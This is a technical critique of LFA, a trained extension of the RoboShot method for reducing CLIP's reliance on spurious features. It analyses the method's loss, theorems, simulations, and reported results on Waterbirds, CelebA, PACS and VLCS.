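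The description is also unclear about whether the loss uses the raw directions or the perpendicular ones from the QR decomposition. It presumably uses the perpendicular ones, since the symbols v and u are the same as in RoboShot's algorithm. If so, their signs need checking, because common QR routines may return a column pointing the opposite way from the original difference. This is harmless in RoboShot but reverses that direction's contribution to the LFA loss.

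The appendix lists the learning rates and batch sizes that Adila and colleagues tried, but not the ones they selected. They tried nine combinations for CelebA and 12 for every other dataset. Anyone repeating the experiment has to run the search again with their own validation set.

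## What the mathematics and simulations imply

Adila and colleagues prove two theorems about RoboShot's closed formula and test them in simulations. They do not analyse the trained matrix Π, but the loss given in their paper is simple enough to solve exactly. The solution below is not in the paper, and it describes their experiments only if their code uses the loss as printed, without rescaling Πx first.

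### A loss with no minimum

Let μ be the mean embedding of all the unlabelled images, with v̄ and ū still the mean spurious and useful directions. Because inner products are linear, the average loss over the training set simplifies to

average loss = ⟨Πμ, v̄ − ū⟩

The average loss depends on the images only through their mean, so training on 4,795 different bird photographs gives the same average loss as training on 4,795 copies of that mean.

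A linear function that is not constant has no minimum. The gradient of this one, (v̄ − ū)μᵀ, is the same whatever Π is, so every step of full-batch training makes the same change. After T steps at learning rate η,

Π = Π₀ + τ(ū − v̄)μᵀ, where τ = ηT

and the loss has fallen by τ‖ū − v̄‖²‖μ‖². It keeps falling at that rate for as long as training runs. Nothing in the loss indicates when to stop, so that decision rests entirely on the limit of 300 epochs and the labelled validation set.

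Training in small batches hardly changes the result. Each batch uses its own mean instead of μ, and over an epoch of equal-sized batches those means average to μ. The order of the batches makes no difference, because the gradient does not depend on Π. Momentum changes the weight of each batch mean, but the total change to Π is still ū − v̄ multiplied by a single row vector.

A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of one row. Training may change all 262,144 entries of Π, but it adjusts only one quantity, τ. Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs affect the classifier only through τ, so the search over 12 combinations of settings varies only τ, and two runs that reach the same τ produce essentially the same classifier. If the published learning rates are powers of ten, τ reaches at most 0.0225 on Waterbirds, 0.076 on CelebA and 0.002 on PACS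 and VLCS.

An easy way to test whether the code behaves like this is to subtract the mean from every embedding. This makes μ zero, so full-batch training should leave Π₀ unchanged.

### What training does to predictions

For two classes with vectors c¹ and c⁰, the classifier picks class 1 when the score gap ⟨Πx, c¹ − c⁰⟩ is positive. Let g₀(x) be the gap under the starting matrix Π₀. Training changes it to

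g(x) = g₀(x) + τa⟨μ, x⟩, where a = ⟨ū − v̄, c¹ − c⁰⟩

The number a is the same for every image. Only ⟨μ, x⟩ varies, and it measures how closely an image resembles the average training image.

If ⟨μ, x⟩ were also the same for every image, training would add a constant to all the gaps, which is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. All images would move towards the same class, raising accuracy for the groups in that class and lowering it for the groups in the other. Such a shift could not help both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. At most, it could improve worst-group accuracy by balancing the weakest group of one class against the weakest group of the other.

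A similar statement holds even when ⟨μ, x⟩ varies, provided it is positive. The classifier then picks class 1 when

g₀(x) / ⟨μ, x⟩ > −τa

Training doesn't change the left-hand side, so the order of the images stays fixed and only the cut-off moves. If a landbird on water ranks above a waterbird on land, no cut-off will classify both correctly. With more than two classes, the score of class c changes by τ⟨ū − v̄, c⟩⟨μ, x⟩, so training raises or lowers each class's score in proportions fixed before it begins.

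Moving a threshold can still help. CLIP's threshold of zero is somewhat arbitrary, because if "a waterbird" lies closer than "a landbird" to photographs in general, the scores for every image are biased towards "waterbird". RoboShot can also introduce a bias. Rejecting a unit vector v lowers the gap by ⟨x, v⟩⟨v, c¹ − c⁰⟩, and part of ⟨x, v⟩ may be common to all the images. A suitable τ could cancel either bias, as long as a has the right sign.

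Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, show how large the benefit can be. They took networks trained in the ordinary way and multiplied each class's score by its own constant, chosen on a validation set with group annotations. For two classes with positive scores, this is equivalent to moving a threshold on the ratio of the scores. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 82.8% on CelebA and from 76.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds. These networks learned from class labels, so the gains may not carry over to CLIP. Still, they suggest testing RoboShot with a threshold tuned on the same validation labels as LFA, a baseline that Adila and colleagues left out.

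### How tightly CLIP's image embeddings cluster

How close LFA comes to a pure threshold shift depends on how much ⟨μ, x⟩ varies. For embeddings scaled to length one, the length of their mean, ‖μ‖, is a useful summary. It is near 0 if the embeddings point evenly in all directions and 1 if they are identical. The average cosine similarity is ‖μ‖ between an image and the mean, and ‖μ‖² between two random images.

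Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap: Understanding the Modality Gap*, called this clustering a "cone effect". Using 5,000 everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, they found an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of embeddings from CLIP's image transformer, with a minimum of 0.05. That average implies a ‖μ‖ of about 0.69. Their list of the network's last layers suggests that they took the vectors just before CLIP's final linear map, so the figure may not apply exactly to the embeddings that LFA uses. The effect does not depend on training, since a ResNet with random weights gave an average cosine of 0.99.

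Later measurements mostly agree. Levi and Gilboa's *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) studied CLIP ViT-B/32, the model on which Adila and colleagues tested LFA. On MS-COCO, before rescaling to length one, the mean image embedding was 0.94 times as long as the vector of standard deviations, which corresponds to a ‖μ‖ of roughly 0.68. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower estimate, with an average cosine of around 0.3, which corresponds to a ‖μ‖ of about 0.55.

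The type of image also matters. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured ‖μ‖ directly for ViT-B/32 on eight datasets:

| Images | ‖μ‖ |
|---|---|
| Social-media posts (Fakeddit) | 0.654 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO-QA) | 0.691 |
| Food (Recipes5k) | 0.810 |
| Indoor scenes (DAQUAR) | 0.862 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.920 |
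| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.970 |
| Retinas (BRSET and mBRSET) | 0.986 |

Less varied collections cluster more tightly. Waterbirds contains only birds and CelebA only faces, so both probably have higher average cosines than the everyday photographs, though none of these studies measured them. For the X-rays and retinas, the threshold reading should be almost exact, because cosines that average 0.97 and cannot exceed 1 cannot vary much.

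An average cosine of 0.69 with the mean leaves more room for images to vary. If the remaining variation were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, an image's cosine with the mean would have a standard deviation of only 0.03, or about 5% of its average. But Levi and Gilboa found that a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, so the true spread could be considerably larger.

They also define an image's "conformity" as its average cosine with all the other images in a set. For embeddings of length one, this is almost exactly ⟨μ, x⟩, the factor by which LFA scales its shift. They found that conformity was high for common scenes and low for pictures of distinctive people or objects, so LFA should move the scores of typical images more than those of unusual ones.

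*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Waterbirds, arguing that common combinations, such as waterbirds on water, lie near the overall mean and rare ones further out. If so, LFA's shift would be weakest on the minority groups it is meant to help. Using a distance that accounts for the spread of each group, the paper found that with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, landbirds on water were closer to the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" than waterbirds on land were. This shows that the background misleads CLIP, but not how far each group lies from the overall mean.

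A single mean is also a crude description of a varied dataset. In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean, equalised the variation in all directions and modelled what was left as a mixture of clusters. They compared this model with a single Gaussian at detecting images unlike those in MS-COCO. With each detector set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the single Gaussian wrongly accepted 67.76% of the unfamiliar ones, and the mixture 48.00%. This result is compatible with a large shared mean, because they removed the mean first. But where classes or styles form separate clusters, as photographs and sketches may in PACS, ⟨μ, x⟩ can differ systematically between them, and LFA would then shift each cluster differently.

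### An example with three coordinates

In a simple model, each bird photograph has three coordinates: a component shared by all photographs, a background and a bird. The shared component is always 1. The background is 0.7 for water and −0.7 for land, and the bird is 0.3 for a waterbird and −0.3 for a landbird. A landbird over water is (1, 0.7, −0.3), which is the image from the earlier RoboShot example with a shared component added. With these numbers, the average cosine between an image and the balanced mean is 0.80, close to the figure for food photographs.

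The class vectors differ by c¹ − c⁰ = (0, 0.8, 1.2), where class 1 is "waterbird". Suppose the directions are perfect, with v = (0, 1, 0) for water minus land and u = (0, 0, 1) for waterbird minus landbird. RoboShot then removes the background component of each embedding and doubles the bird component. The gap is 0.72 for every waterbird and −0.72 for every landbird, so RoboShot classifies all four groups correctly before training starts.

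In this example, ū − v̄ is (0, −1, 1), so a = −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4. With equally large groups, the background and bird components cancel in the mean, leaving μ = (1, 0, 0), and ⟨μ, x⟩ is 1 for every image. Training therefore adds 0.4τ to every gap, which only shifts the classification threshold. Once τ passes 1.8, the classifier classifies every landbird as a waterbird, and worst-group accuracy drops from 100% to zero. Over the same period, the loss falls steadily from 0 to −3.6.

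The Waterbirds training set is unbalanced, with 74% of its images having land backgrounds and 77% showing landbirds. Its mean in this example is (1, −0.338, −0.161), which is shifted towards land and landbirds. The table compares the two cases at τ = 1.6.

| Group | Share of training set | ⟨μ, x⟩, Waterbirds mean | Gap before training | Gap after, balanced mean | Gap after, Waterbirds mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
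| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 1.28 | −0.72 | −0.08 | 0.10 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 0.81 | −0.72 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 1.19 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.48 |

The classifier still gets every group right with the balanced mean, but it gets the largest group wrong with the Waterbirds mean. Training also makes the decision depend on the background again, because it pushes images with land backgrounds towards "waterbird" more strongly than images with water backgrounds. This effect is the reverse of CLIP's original error, so it would help if RoboShot had left some of that error in place. Here RoboShot left none, so the effect does harm.

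Balancing the unlabelled images would remove the lean, but this requires the group annotations that LFA is meant to avoid. It would also waste data. Seo and Han note that cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest discards 95% of the training set.

The published settings keep τ far below 1.6, but real score gaps are also much smaller than 0.72. When Adila and colleagues compared photographs of colours and squares with the matching words, the average cosines were 0.21 to 0.24, so the gap between two similar classes is presumably a few hundredths at most. With one spurious direction perpendicular to one useful direction, class vectors with a cosine of 0.8, and a ‖μ‖ of 0.8, the highest τ on Waterbirds could shift a typical gap by at most 0.013, which is enough to flip images near the boundary. On PACS and VLCS the limit would be about a tenth as large.

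### The sign problem

In the example above, a came out positive because of the order in which the phrases were subtracted. That order is arbitrary and makes no difference to RoboShot, but for LFA it decides which class gains:

| v | u | a | Class favoured by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| water − land | waterbird − landbird | 0.4 | waterbird |
| land − water | waterbird − landbird | 2.0 | waterbird |
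| water − land | landbird − waterbird | −2.0 | landbird |
| land − water | landbird − waterbird | −0.4 | landbird |

The order also changes the speed by a factor of five. A researcher can use the validation set to reject a harmful shift by choosing a run with a very small τ, but cannot use it to reverse the shift's direction, because every candidate lies on the same side of Π₀.

The underlying problem is that the loss keeps falling as the alignment with v falls, without limit. A clean rejection gives the ideal value, ⟨Π₀x, v⟩ = 0, where the embedding contains neither water nor land. But the loss is no flatter there than elsewhere, so training pushes the alignment below zero. In the balanced example, at τ = 0.5, every image has a background coordinate of −0.5, which corresponds to land. The loss also falls as ⟨Πx, u⟩ rises for every image, so training makes landbirds look more like waterbirds,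 raising their bird coordinate from −0.6 after RoboShot to −0.1.

Using several directions weakens the gradient without correcting it. The directions enter the gradient only through their averages v̄ and ū, and the mean of ten perpendicular unit vectors has length 0.32. Because only the averages matter, training can lower the average alignment while raising alignment with some individual directions.

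A squared penalty would solve the problem for the spurious directions. The mean of ⟨Πx, v⟩² is the same for v and −v, cannot fall below zero, and reaches zero only when no training image has any component left along v. Its gradient is

2vvᵀΠC, where C is the mean of xxᵀ

C depends on both the images' variation and their mean, so this loss would still provide a training signal after the mean was subtracted. In the example, though, it would provide none, because RoboShot has already reduced the penalty to zero. The loss would provide a signal only where Π₀ did not fully remove a spurious direction, because of renormalisation or overlap with the useful directions.

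Squaring is not enough for the useful directions, since a reward of −⟨Πx, u⟩² still has no lower bound. A margin supplies one. The loss

max(0, m − |⟨Πx, u⟩|)

is positive while an image's alignment with u is smaller than m in either direction, and zero after that. It would push waterbirds up and landbirds down, and an image that had reached the margin would stop contributing to the gradient. It has a weakness of its own: for an image that starts on the wrong side of zero, it strengthens the mistake. Without class labels, no loss of this kind can tell which side is correct.

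### The noise model behind RoboShot

The theorems of Adila and colleagues address a different question, namely how accurate the directions must be for RoboShot's formula to work. The model behind them assumes that embeddings are made of k concepts, each represented by a unit vector zᵢ perpendicular to all the others. Of these concepts, S are spurious, R are useful and B are benign, meaning irrelevant to the task, so k = S + R + B. An image is

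x = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is the amount of concept i in the image. The language model supplies one direction for each spurious or useful concept. The direction aimed at concept t is

vᵗ = Σᵢ γᵢₜzᵢ

Here γₜₜ is the signal, a fixed number that gives the amount of the intended concept in the direction. The other coefficients are noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. (The model allows a separate noise level for benign concepts, but the bounds use σ throughout.)

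RoboShot's output is then Σᵢ Aᵢzᵢ, so Aᵢ is the amount of concept i after the edit. The theorems calculate Aᵢ from a simplified formula, which computes every component from the original x and applies all the subtractions and additions at once. The actual algorithm first makes the directions perpendicular, then applies the edits in sequence and renormalises.

Adila and colleagues support the model with a small test of whether benign components behave like noise that averages out. For four colours and the concept "square", they asked a language model for related concepts, averaged the text embeddings, and compared the average with about 100 photographs of each concept from an image search. In all five cases, the average was closer to the photographs than the single word's embedding, by 0.004 to 0.016 in cosine similarity. This is weak support, because averaging many texts might bring an embedding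 closer to photographs in general. Averaging unrelated concepts would have been a useful control.

In the model, benign coefficients in images also have a mean of zero, which conflicts with the clustering described above. CLIP's image embeddings share a large component. If they did not, μ would be zero in a dataset with balanced groups, and LFA's loss would provide no training signal.

### The two theorems

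Theorem 4.1 limits how much of a spurious concept s remains on average:

|E[Aₛ]| ≤ (k − 1)|αₛ|σ²/γₛₛ² + Σₜ≠ₛ |αₛ|σ²/γₜₜ²

E denotes the average over random draws of the noise, and the sum runs over all the other spurious and useful directions. The first term comes from impurities in the direction aimed at s, and the second from traces of s in the other directions. Both terms shrink with the square of the noise, and nothing of the concept remains if the directions are perfect.

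For the landbird over water, the water coefficient αₛ is 0.7. With one spurious, one useful and one benign concept, a signal of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the bound on the remaining water coefficient is 0.014 + 0.007 = 0.021. This is 3% of the original 0.7, so on average at least 97% of the water component is removed.

The factor k − 1 makes the result much weaker in a large space. With 512 concepts and the same σ, the first term alone is 3.6, five times the original amount of water, so the bound says nothing. Adila and colleagues also prove a sharper version for rejection alone, in which the first term becomes

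|αₛ|(k − 1)σ² / (γₛₛ² + (k − 1)σ²)

With 512 concepts, this comes to 84% of the original water, which in this case is close to the true average. The 511 small errors add up to a vector more than twice as long as the signal, so v points mostly in other directions. Removing at least half of the water on average would require σ to be below about 4% of the signal.

Theorem 4.2 concerns a useful concept r:

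E[Aᵣ] ≥ (1 + γᵣᵣ² / (γᵣᵣ² + (k − 1)σ²)) αᵣ

When the directions are perfect, the useful component doubles. At σ = 0.1, it grows by a factor of at least 1.98 with three concepts and at least 1.16 with 512 concepts, by the theorem.

The theorem assumes that αₛ ≤ 0 for every spurious concept, which is odd because the landbird over water has a positive amount of water. The assumption comes from an apparent slip in the proof. One step drops a term containing αₛ on the grounds that it can only help, but expanding the formula gives a term containing αᵣ instead. When αᵣ is positive, this term is a loss, because RoboShot removes some of the useful concept when it rejects a noisy spurious direction. A corrected bound subtracts σ²/γₛₛ² from the factor for each spurious direction and needs no assumption about αₛ. The difference is small when the noise is small. In the three-concept case, the true factor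 is about 1.971, just below the printed bound of 1.980.

Both theorems describe averages over many sets of noisy directions, but a user has only one set. Errors that cancel in the average can be large in a single set. For the landbird over water with a shared component of 1, the remaining water component has a standard deviation of about 0.11 at σ = 0.1, five times the bound on its average. Most of this variation comes from the shared component, which every photograph has, so a single noisy direction gives all the images nearly the same error. This amounts to a threshold shift, which LFA's training could partly undo.

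Neither theorem includes the class vectors, so the results describe what an embedding contains and do not guarantee any gain in accuracy. They also do not apply to the trained matrix.

### The simulations

Adila and colleagues first simulated a space with one useful, one spurious and one benign dimension. The class vectors were (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each of the four groups had 2,500 points, centred at 1 or −1 on the useful and spurious dimensions and at 0.5 on the benign one, with a noise setting of 0.5. They varied σ, the noise in the directions, and repeated the experiment 100 times. RoboShot restored worst-group accuracy and raised average accuracy when σ was up to 10 to 20% of the signal.

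The results can be checked by hand, assuming that 0.5 is the standard deviation. Before any edit, the useful and spurious dimensions cancel in the minority groups, so the classifier is right half the time. In the other two groups the dimensions reinforce each other, and accuracy is about 99.8%. Rejecting a perfect spurious direction brings every group to 97.7%, a large gain for the minority groups and a small loss for the others. If the direction contains 0.2 of the useful concept for each 1 of the spurious one, the worst group scores about 94%, and with 0.5 it scores about 81%. This gradual decline is consistent with the simulation.

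However, the tolerance of 10 to 20% does not apply to CLIP. Only one coordinate of the simulated spurious direction has substantial noise, because the benign noise was fixed at 0.01. With 512 concepts, the same total error would allow noise of less than 1% of the signal in each coordinate. Whether real directions have so little noise depends on how many concepts an image embedding contains, which is unknown.

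Neither simulation trained Π, but its effect in this one can be calculated. The groups are equally large, so μ has only a benign component. With perfect directions, a is 2 − 2 = 0, and LFA would change no predictions. With noisy directions, a is as likely to be negative as positive.

The other simulation tested how many directions RoboShot needs. It used 36 dimensions, with 12 useful, 12 spurious and 12 benign concepts. It added directions one at a time until each useful and spurious concept had one, then added more noisy directions for the same concepts. Average and worst-group accuracy both peaked when the number of directions matched the subspace's rank, or number of independent dimensions, which was 12. Further directions lowered accuracy because they added noise without covering new concepts.

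This test was harder than the three-dimensional one because the benign noise in the directions was as large as the signal, so a typical direction had a cosine of at most about 0.28 with the concept it was aimed at. Accuracy still improved, which is encouraging for a method built on a language model's guesses. But the test was also easier, because the spurious components were only half as strong as the useful ones. If the class vectors followed the pattern of the three-dimensional test, classification without any editing would already get about 89% of the worst group right. The best number of directions was also known in advance. For a real task, nobody knows the rank of the spurious subspace, and a language model asked for more differences will usually supply them.

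## What the authors' benchmarks show

The only published measurements of LFA come from one experiment, which Adila and colleagues ran in 2023 and 2024. They used CLIP ViT-B/32 and four image datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, PACS and VLCS. On each dataset they trained Π with five random seeds, chose the model with the best validation performance, and scored it on test images. They did this once with the full validation set and once with 100 random validation images.

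The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five seeds after the ± sign. Zero-shot classification and RoboShot involve no randomness, so they have no spread.

| Dataset | Measure | Zero-shot | RoboShot | LFA, full validation set | LFA, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | average | 80.7 | 82.0 | 83.8 ± 0.74 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | worst group | 27.9 | 54.5 | 55.2 ± 0.75 | 53.6 ± 1.76 |
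| CelebA | average | 80.1 | 84.8 | 86.7 ± 0.81 | 86.5 ± 0.72 |
| CelebA | worst group | 72.7 | 80.5 | 83.4 ± 1.02 | 83.8 ± 1.17 |
| PACS | average | 96.7 (all images) | 95.6 | 96.6 ± 0.43 | 96.9 ± 0.38 |
| PACS | worst group | 82.1 (all images) | 79.7 | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 82.5 ± 2.16 |
| VLCS | average | 75.6 (all images) | 74.1 | 76.3 ± 1.27 | 77.0 ± 0.35 |
| VLCS | worst group | 20.5 (all images) | 25.0 | 36.5 ± 5.0 | 37.4 ± 3.34 |

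The zero-shot scores come from a separate experiment in the same paper. For Waterbirds and CelebA, both experiments used the standard test sets, so the columns are comparable. For PACS and VLCS, the zero-shot scores cover the whole dataset, while the other columns cover a random 20% of it.

RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on PACS is 86.3% on the full dataset and 79.7% on the 20% split. On VLCS it drops from 33.0% to 25.0%. The formula is the same in both cases, and only the test images differ. Some drop is expected because worst-group accuracy is a minimum over many groups, and when the groups are smaller, one of them is more likely to do badly by chance. LFA's 84.3% on the PACS split is therefore an improvement over RoboShot on the same images, even though it is lower than RoboShot's score on the full dataset.

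### What the formula contributes and what training adds

RoboShot's closed formula and LFA's training each change worst-group accuracy, and readers can use the table to roughly separate the two effects. For PACS and VLCS, the two gains come from different test images, so they should not be added.

| Dataset | Zero-shot to RoboShot | RoboShot to LFA, full validation set | RoboShot to LFA, 100 labels |
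|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +26.6 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| CelebA | +7.8 | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| PACS | +4.2 (all images) | +4.6 | +2.8 |
| VLCS | +12.5 (all images) | +11.5 | +12.4 |

Training helps least on Waterbirds, the benchmark that best fits the idea of a spurious direction. Nearly all of the improvement there comes from the formula, and with 100 labels the trained matrix does slightly worse than RoboShot. On CelebA, the formula accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Training seems to matter most on PACS and VLCS, which test a change of domain more than reliance on a single misleading cue.

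Even after both steps, CLIP misclassifies about 45% of the worst group in Waterbirds. Adila and colleagues also achieved part of the improvement without editing any embeddings, by naming the background in the class prompts, as in "waterbird with land background". This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 27.9% to 43.5%. On CelebA the same approach gave 74.9%, compared with 80.5% for RoboShot. Prompting this way requires the user to know the cue beforehand.

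### Spread across seeds

With the full validation set, training improves results by 2.8 standard deviations on CelebA, 3.5 on PACS and 2.3 on VLCS, but by less than one on Waterbirds. With 100 labels, the PACS gain falls to 1.3 standard deviations. The gains on CelebA and VLCS are unlikely to be due to the choice of random seed, and the same may be true of PACS.

With the loss as printed, the same settings should give nearly the same matrix for every seed. Waterbirds and CelebA have fixed splits, so the full validation set is the same each time. Yet the average accuracy on CelebA has a standard deviation of 0.81 points across seeds, or about 160 test images. Either the seeds change something that the paper doesn't describe, such as the subset of training images, or the code's loss differs from the printed one.

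Mean results with 100 labels and with the full validation set are also hard to tell apart. With the full set, worst-group accuracy is higher on Waterbirds and PACS but lower on CelebA and VLCS, and average accuracy is higher only on CelebA. Most of these differences are about one standard deviation or less, so the experiment does not show that extra labels help, although Adila and colleagues write that more validation labels can improve performance further. Noise in model selection may partly explain the mixed results.

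### How many images the gains represent

Running a method with different seeds does not show how much its score depends on which images end up in the test set, and this matters more when the worst group is small. Adila and colleagues list the size of that group as 642 images in Waterbirds, 180 in CelebA, 80 in PACS and 20 in VLCS. The PACS and VLCS figures count the whole dataset, so a 20% test split of VLCS that kept the groups in proportion would hold only about four of those 20 images, and each would account for 25 points of the group's accuracy.

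The reported scores, however, do not fit a group of four images. With four images, each run's accuracy would be a multiple of 25% and the mean of five runs would be a multiple of 5%, but LFA's mean is 36.5%. The listed 20 is probably the size of the smallest group, which may not be the group with the lowest accuracy. On all of VLCS, the zero-shot score of 20.5% and RoboShot's 33.0% match 18 and 29 correct images out of 88, and no group smaller than 88 can produce 33.0%. If the same group was worst in the test split, it had about 18 images there, and LFA's gain of 11.5 points would be about two more correct images.

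PACS is only a little better. Its seven classes and four styles make 28 groups, so a test split of about 2,000 images averages roughly 71 per group, and a gain of 4.6 points in one group is about three images. On Waterbirds, a difference of 0.7 points on 642 images is four or five images.

RoboShot and LFA classify the same test images, so the difference between them depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. A net gain of n images has a standard error of at least √n images, and more if LFA also misclassifies some that RoboShot got right. At best, the gain is 2 ± 1.4 images on VLCS and 3 ± 1.7 on PACS. Neither is strong evidence that LFA would beat RoboShot on the worst group in a new sample.

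On CelebA, the worst group was probably one of the three larger groups rather than the 180 blond men. RoboShot scored 80.5% on the worst group, and a version that only removes spurious directions scored 81.5%. Neither score is possible with 180 images, because 144 and 145 correct would be 80.0% and 80.6%, and 146 and 147 would be 81.1% and 81.7%. The gain of 2.9 points would be only about five images among the 180 blond men, but in a group of 2,500, for example, it would be more than 70 images and well outside sampling error.

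The average scores are the more reliable evidence because they use every test image. Training raised them by 1.0 to 2.9 points on all four datasets, with both sizes of validation set. With the full validation set, this is a net gain of about 380 correctly classified images on CelebA, 47 on VLCS and 20 on PACS.

For Waterbirds, the table implies about 100 images, but that figure depends on an average that may be a misprint. Adila and colleagues list RoboShot's average as 82.0%, but its worst-group accuracy of 54.4% and the reported gap of 28.6 points add up to 83.0%, which is also the average in their ablation table. If 83.0% is correct, training added only 0.8 points to the average, about the size of its standard deviation.

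The evidence best supports the claim that LFA's training slightly raises average accuracy. That is useful, but the method is meant to improve accuracy on the worst group.

### Would a different threshold do the same?

The loss as printed can do little more than move the decision threshold between classes, and the results on CelebA and Waterbirds are consistent with that.

RoboShot misclassifies 15.2% of the CelebA test images. About 15% of the people in the training set are blond, and the test set is presumably similar. Every group scores at least 80.5%, so at most 19.5% of the blond people are misclassified, which accounts for at most about 3 of the 15.2 points. At least 12 points must come from people who are not blond but are labeled blond. A slightly stricter threshold for "blond" would correct many of these errors and raise the average. It would also raise the worst group's accuracy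 if that group is one of the two without blond hair.

The prompts may have caused the problem. Adila and colleagues used "person with dark hair" for the non-blond class, but that class also includes people with grey or light brown hair. For some of those photographs, "person with blond hair" could easily be the closer prompt.

On Waterbirds, landbirds make up 78% of the test images, so predicting "landbird" more often would raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on waterbirds. With 100 labels, average accuracy rose by 2.2 points and worst-group accuracy fell by 0.9. The worst group has 642 images, so it must be one of the two waterbird groups. Other changes to the matrix could produce the same pattern. A direct comparison with a tuned threshold would settle whether a shift towards "landbird" explains the results.

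### Missing comparisons

That comparison would need few labels. Seo and Han repeated their class-specific scaling on CelebA with only 1% of the validation set, about 200 images with group annotations. Worst-group accuracy averaged 79.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, compared with 82.8% using the full validation set. For their network, a few hundred labels made a simple threshold competitive on average, but not reliable.

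A linear probe trained on the same 100 labels is another obvious alternative, since anyone who can run LFA already has them. It would have an advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set, like the test set, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. The training set's misleading correlation between bird and background would be absent. But 100 examples are few for fitting 512 weights, so the probe would need strong regularisation.

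Published results for probes trained on many more labels don't settle how a probe trained on 100 would do. Zhang and Ré's probe misclassified almost all of the worst Waterbirds group. Mertia and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14 at 336-pixel resolution), with extra weight on the rarer class, and reached 73.67% worst-group accuracy. Applying RoboShot to the embeddings before training the same kind of classifier lowered that to 63.60%. Both classifiers used class labels for the whole training set, so it remains open whether RoboShot would also lower accuracy with 100 labels, which is the question that matters for LFA.

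The experiment also doesn't include a run that starts from the identity matrix or report scores for Π₀ before training. These two baselines would isolate the effect of the loss.

Adila and colleagues trained LFA only on ViT-B/32, although they tested RoboShot on three other image-text models (CLIP ViT-L/14, ALIGN and AltCLIP), where its benefits varied widely. They also didn't test LFA on their fifth image dataset, the chest X-rays of CXR14. That dataset would have been an informative test of the threshold explanation because X-ray embeddings cluster so tightly.

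The paper also reports no LFA results for text, although it tests RoboShot on four text datasets. The loss would need to be changed for text, because RoboShot uses no useful directions there and the second term of the loss would have nothing to average.

### Later reruns

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a rerun of LFA. An October 2026 comparison by Mertia and colleagues includes RoboShot's closed formula but not the trained variant. On their conference poster, Adila and colleagues say only that LFA "can give further improvement".

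Another method for vision-language models is also called LFA, which makes searching harder. That method, from *Black Box Few-Shot Adaptation for Vision-Language models*, also works on precomputed image and text features, and the paper's code repository contains supervised and unsupervised variants. Its results on 11 standard image classification datasets concern few-shot adaptation and are not evidence about label-free adaptation.

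## Choosing the final model with a hundred labels

Adila and colleagues used labelled images to choose the matrix behind every LFA score they report. They could not have used the loss to choose, because it has no minimum, and the lowest loss would always come from the last epoch of the run with the highest learning rate and the smallest batches. The labelled validation set therefore determines how far training goes, and this is the only step where LFA uses labels to check whether its predictions are right.

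### What the labels choose between

On Waterbirds, four learning rates and three batch sizes make 12 settings. Each runs for up to 300 epochs, so checking every epoch gives up to 3,600 candidate matrices, while checking only the last epoch gives 12. For CelebA, the numbers are 2,700 and 9.

Comparing 3,600 candidates on 100 images carries much less risk of overfitting than those numbers suggest, because with the loss as printed, the candidates differ essentially in one quantity, τ, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In a two-class task, each image's score gap is linear in τ, so its predicted class can change at most once as τ grows. A hundred images can therefore separate the candidates into at most 101 sets with different predictions, and in practice far fewer, since most images lie well away from the boundary. Many candidates will tie, and the paper gives no rule for breaking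 ties. The choice matters because taking the earliest epoch keeps Π close to its starting point, while taking the latest moves it as far as the labels allow.

Some overfitting remains. Suppose four of the 100 validation images change class somewhere along the path, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. On average, the best candidate will then beat the starting matrix by 1.2 points on those 100 images, even if no candidate is really better. This does not inflate the published scores, which come from separate test images, but a user who has only the 100 labels should not report validation accuracy as the expected accuracy.

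Choosing the final model in effect uses the labels to fit one number. This is still supervised learning, though only a small amount, about as much as tuning a decision threshold on the same images.

### Two readings of "best validation performance"

Adila and colleagues say only that they picked the model with the "best validation performance". If they meant average accuracy, 100 class labels are enough, but if they meant worst-group accuracy, each of those images also needs a group annotation. Waterbirds and CelebA come with these annotations, so benchmarking on them takes no extra labeling, but a user with a new task would have to add the annotations.

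It seems more likely that the final model was chosen by average accuracy, at least in the runs with 100 labels. PACS has 28 groups, so a random 100 images contain fewer than four per group on average, and VLCS has 20 groups of very unequal size. With groups this small, a single hard image can set the worst-group score to zero for every candidate, so the score can't distinguish between them. On Waterbirds with 100 labels, average accuracy was higher than RoboShot's and worst-group accuracy was slightly lower, which also fits selection by average accuracy. None of this is proof, since noise could have produced the same pattern.

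Selecting by average accuracy can give a different matrix from selecting by worst-group accuracy. Most of the birds in Waterbirds are landbirds, so a matrix that shifts predictions towards "landbird" can raise average accuracy. If the weakest group consists of waterbirds, the same shift lowers worst-group accuracy.

Selecting on average accuracy is also safer on Waterbirds than it would be elsewhere, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. Half of its images show a bird against the "wrong" background, compared with 5% of the training set, so a classifier that relies on the background has low average accuracy on it. Someone who labels 100 random images from their own data usually won't get a sample balanced in this way.

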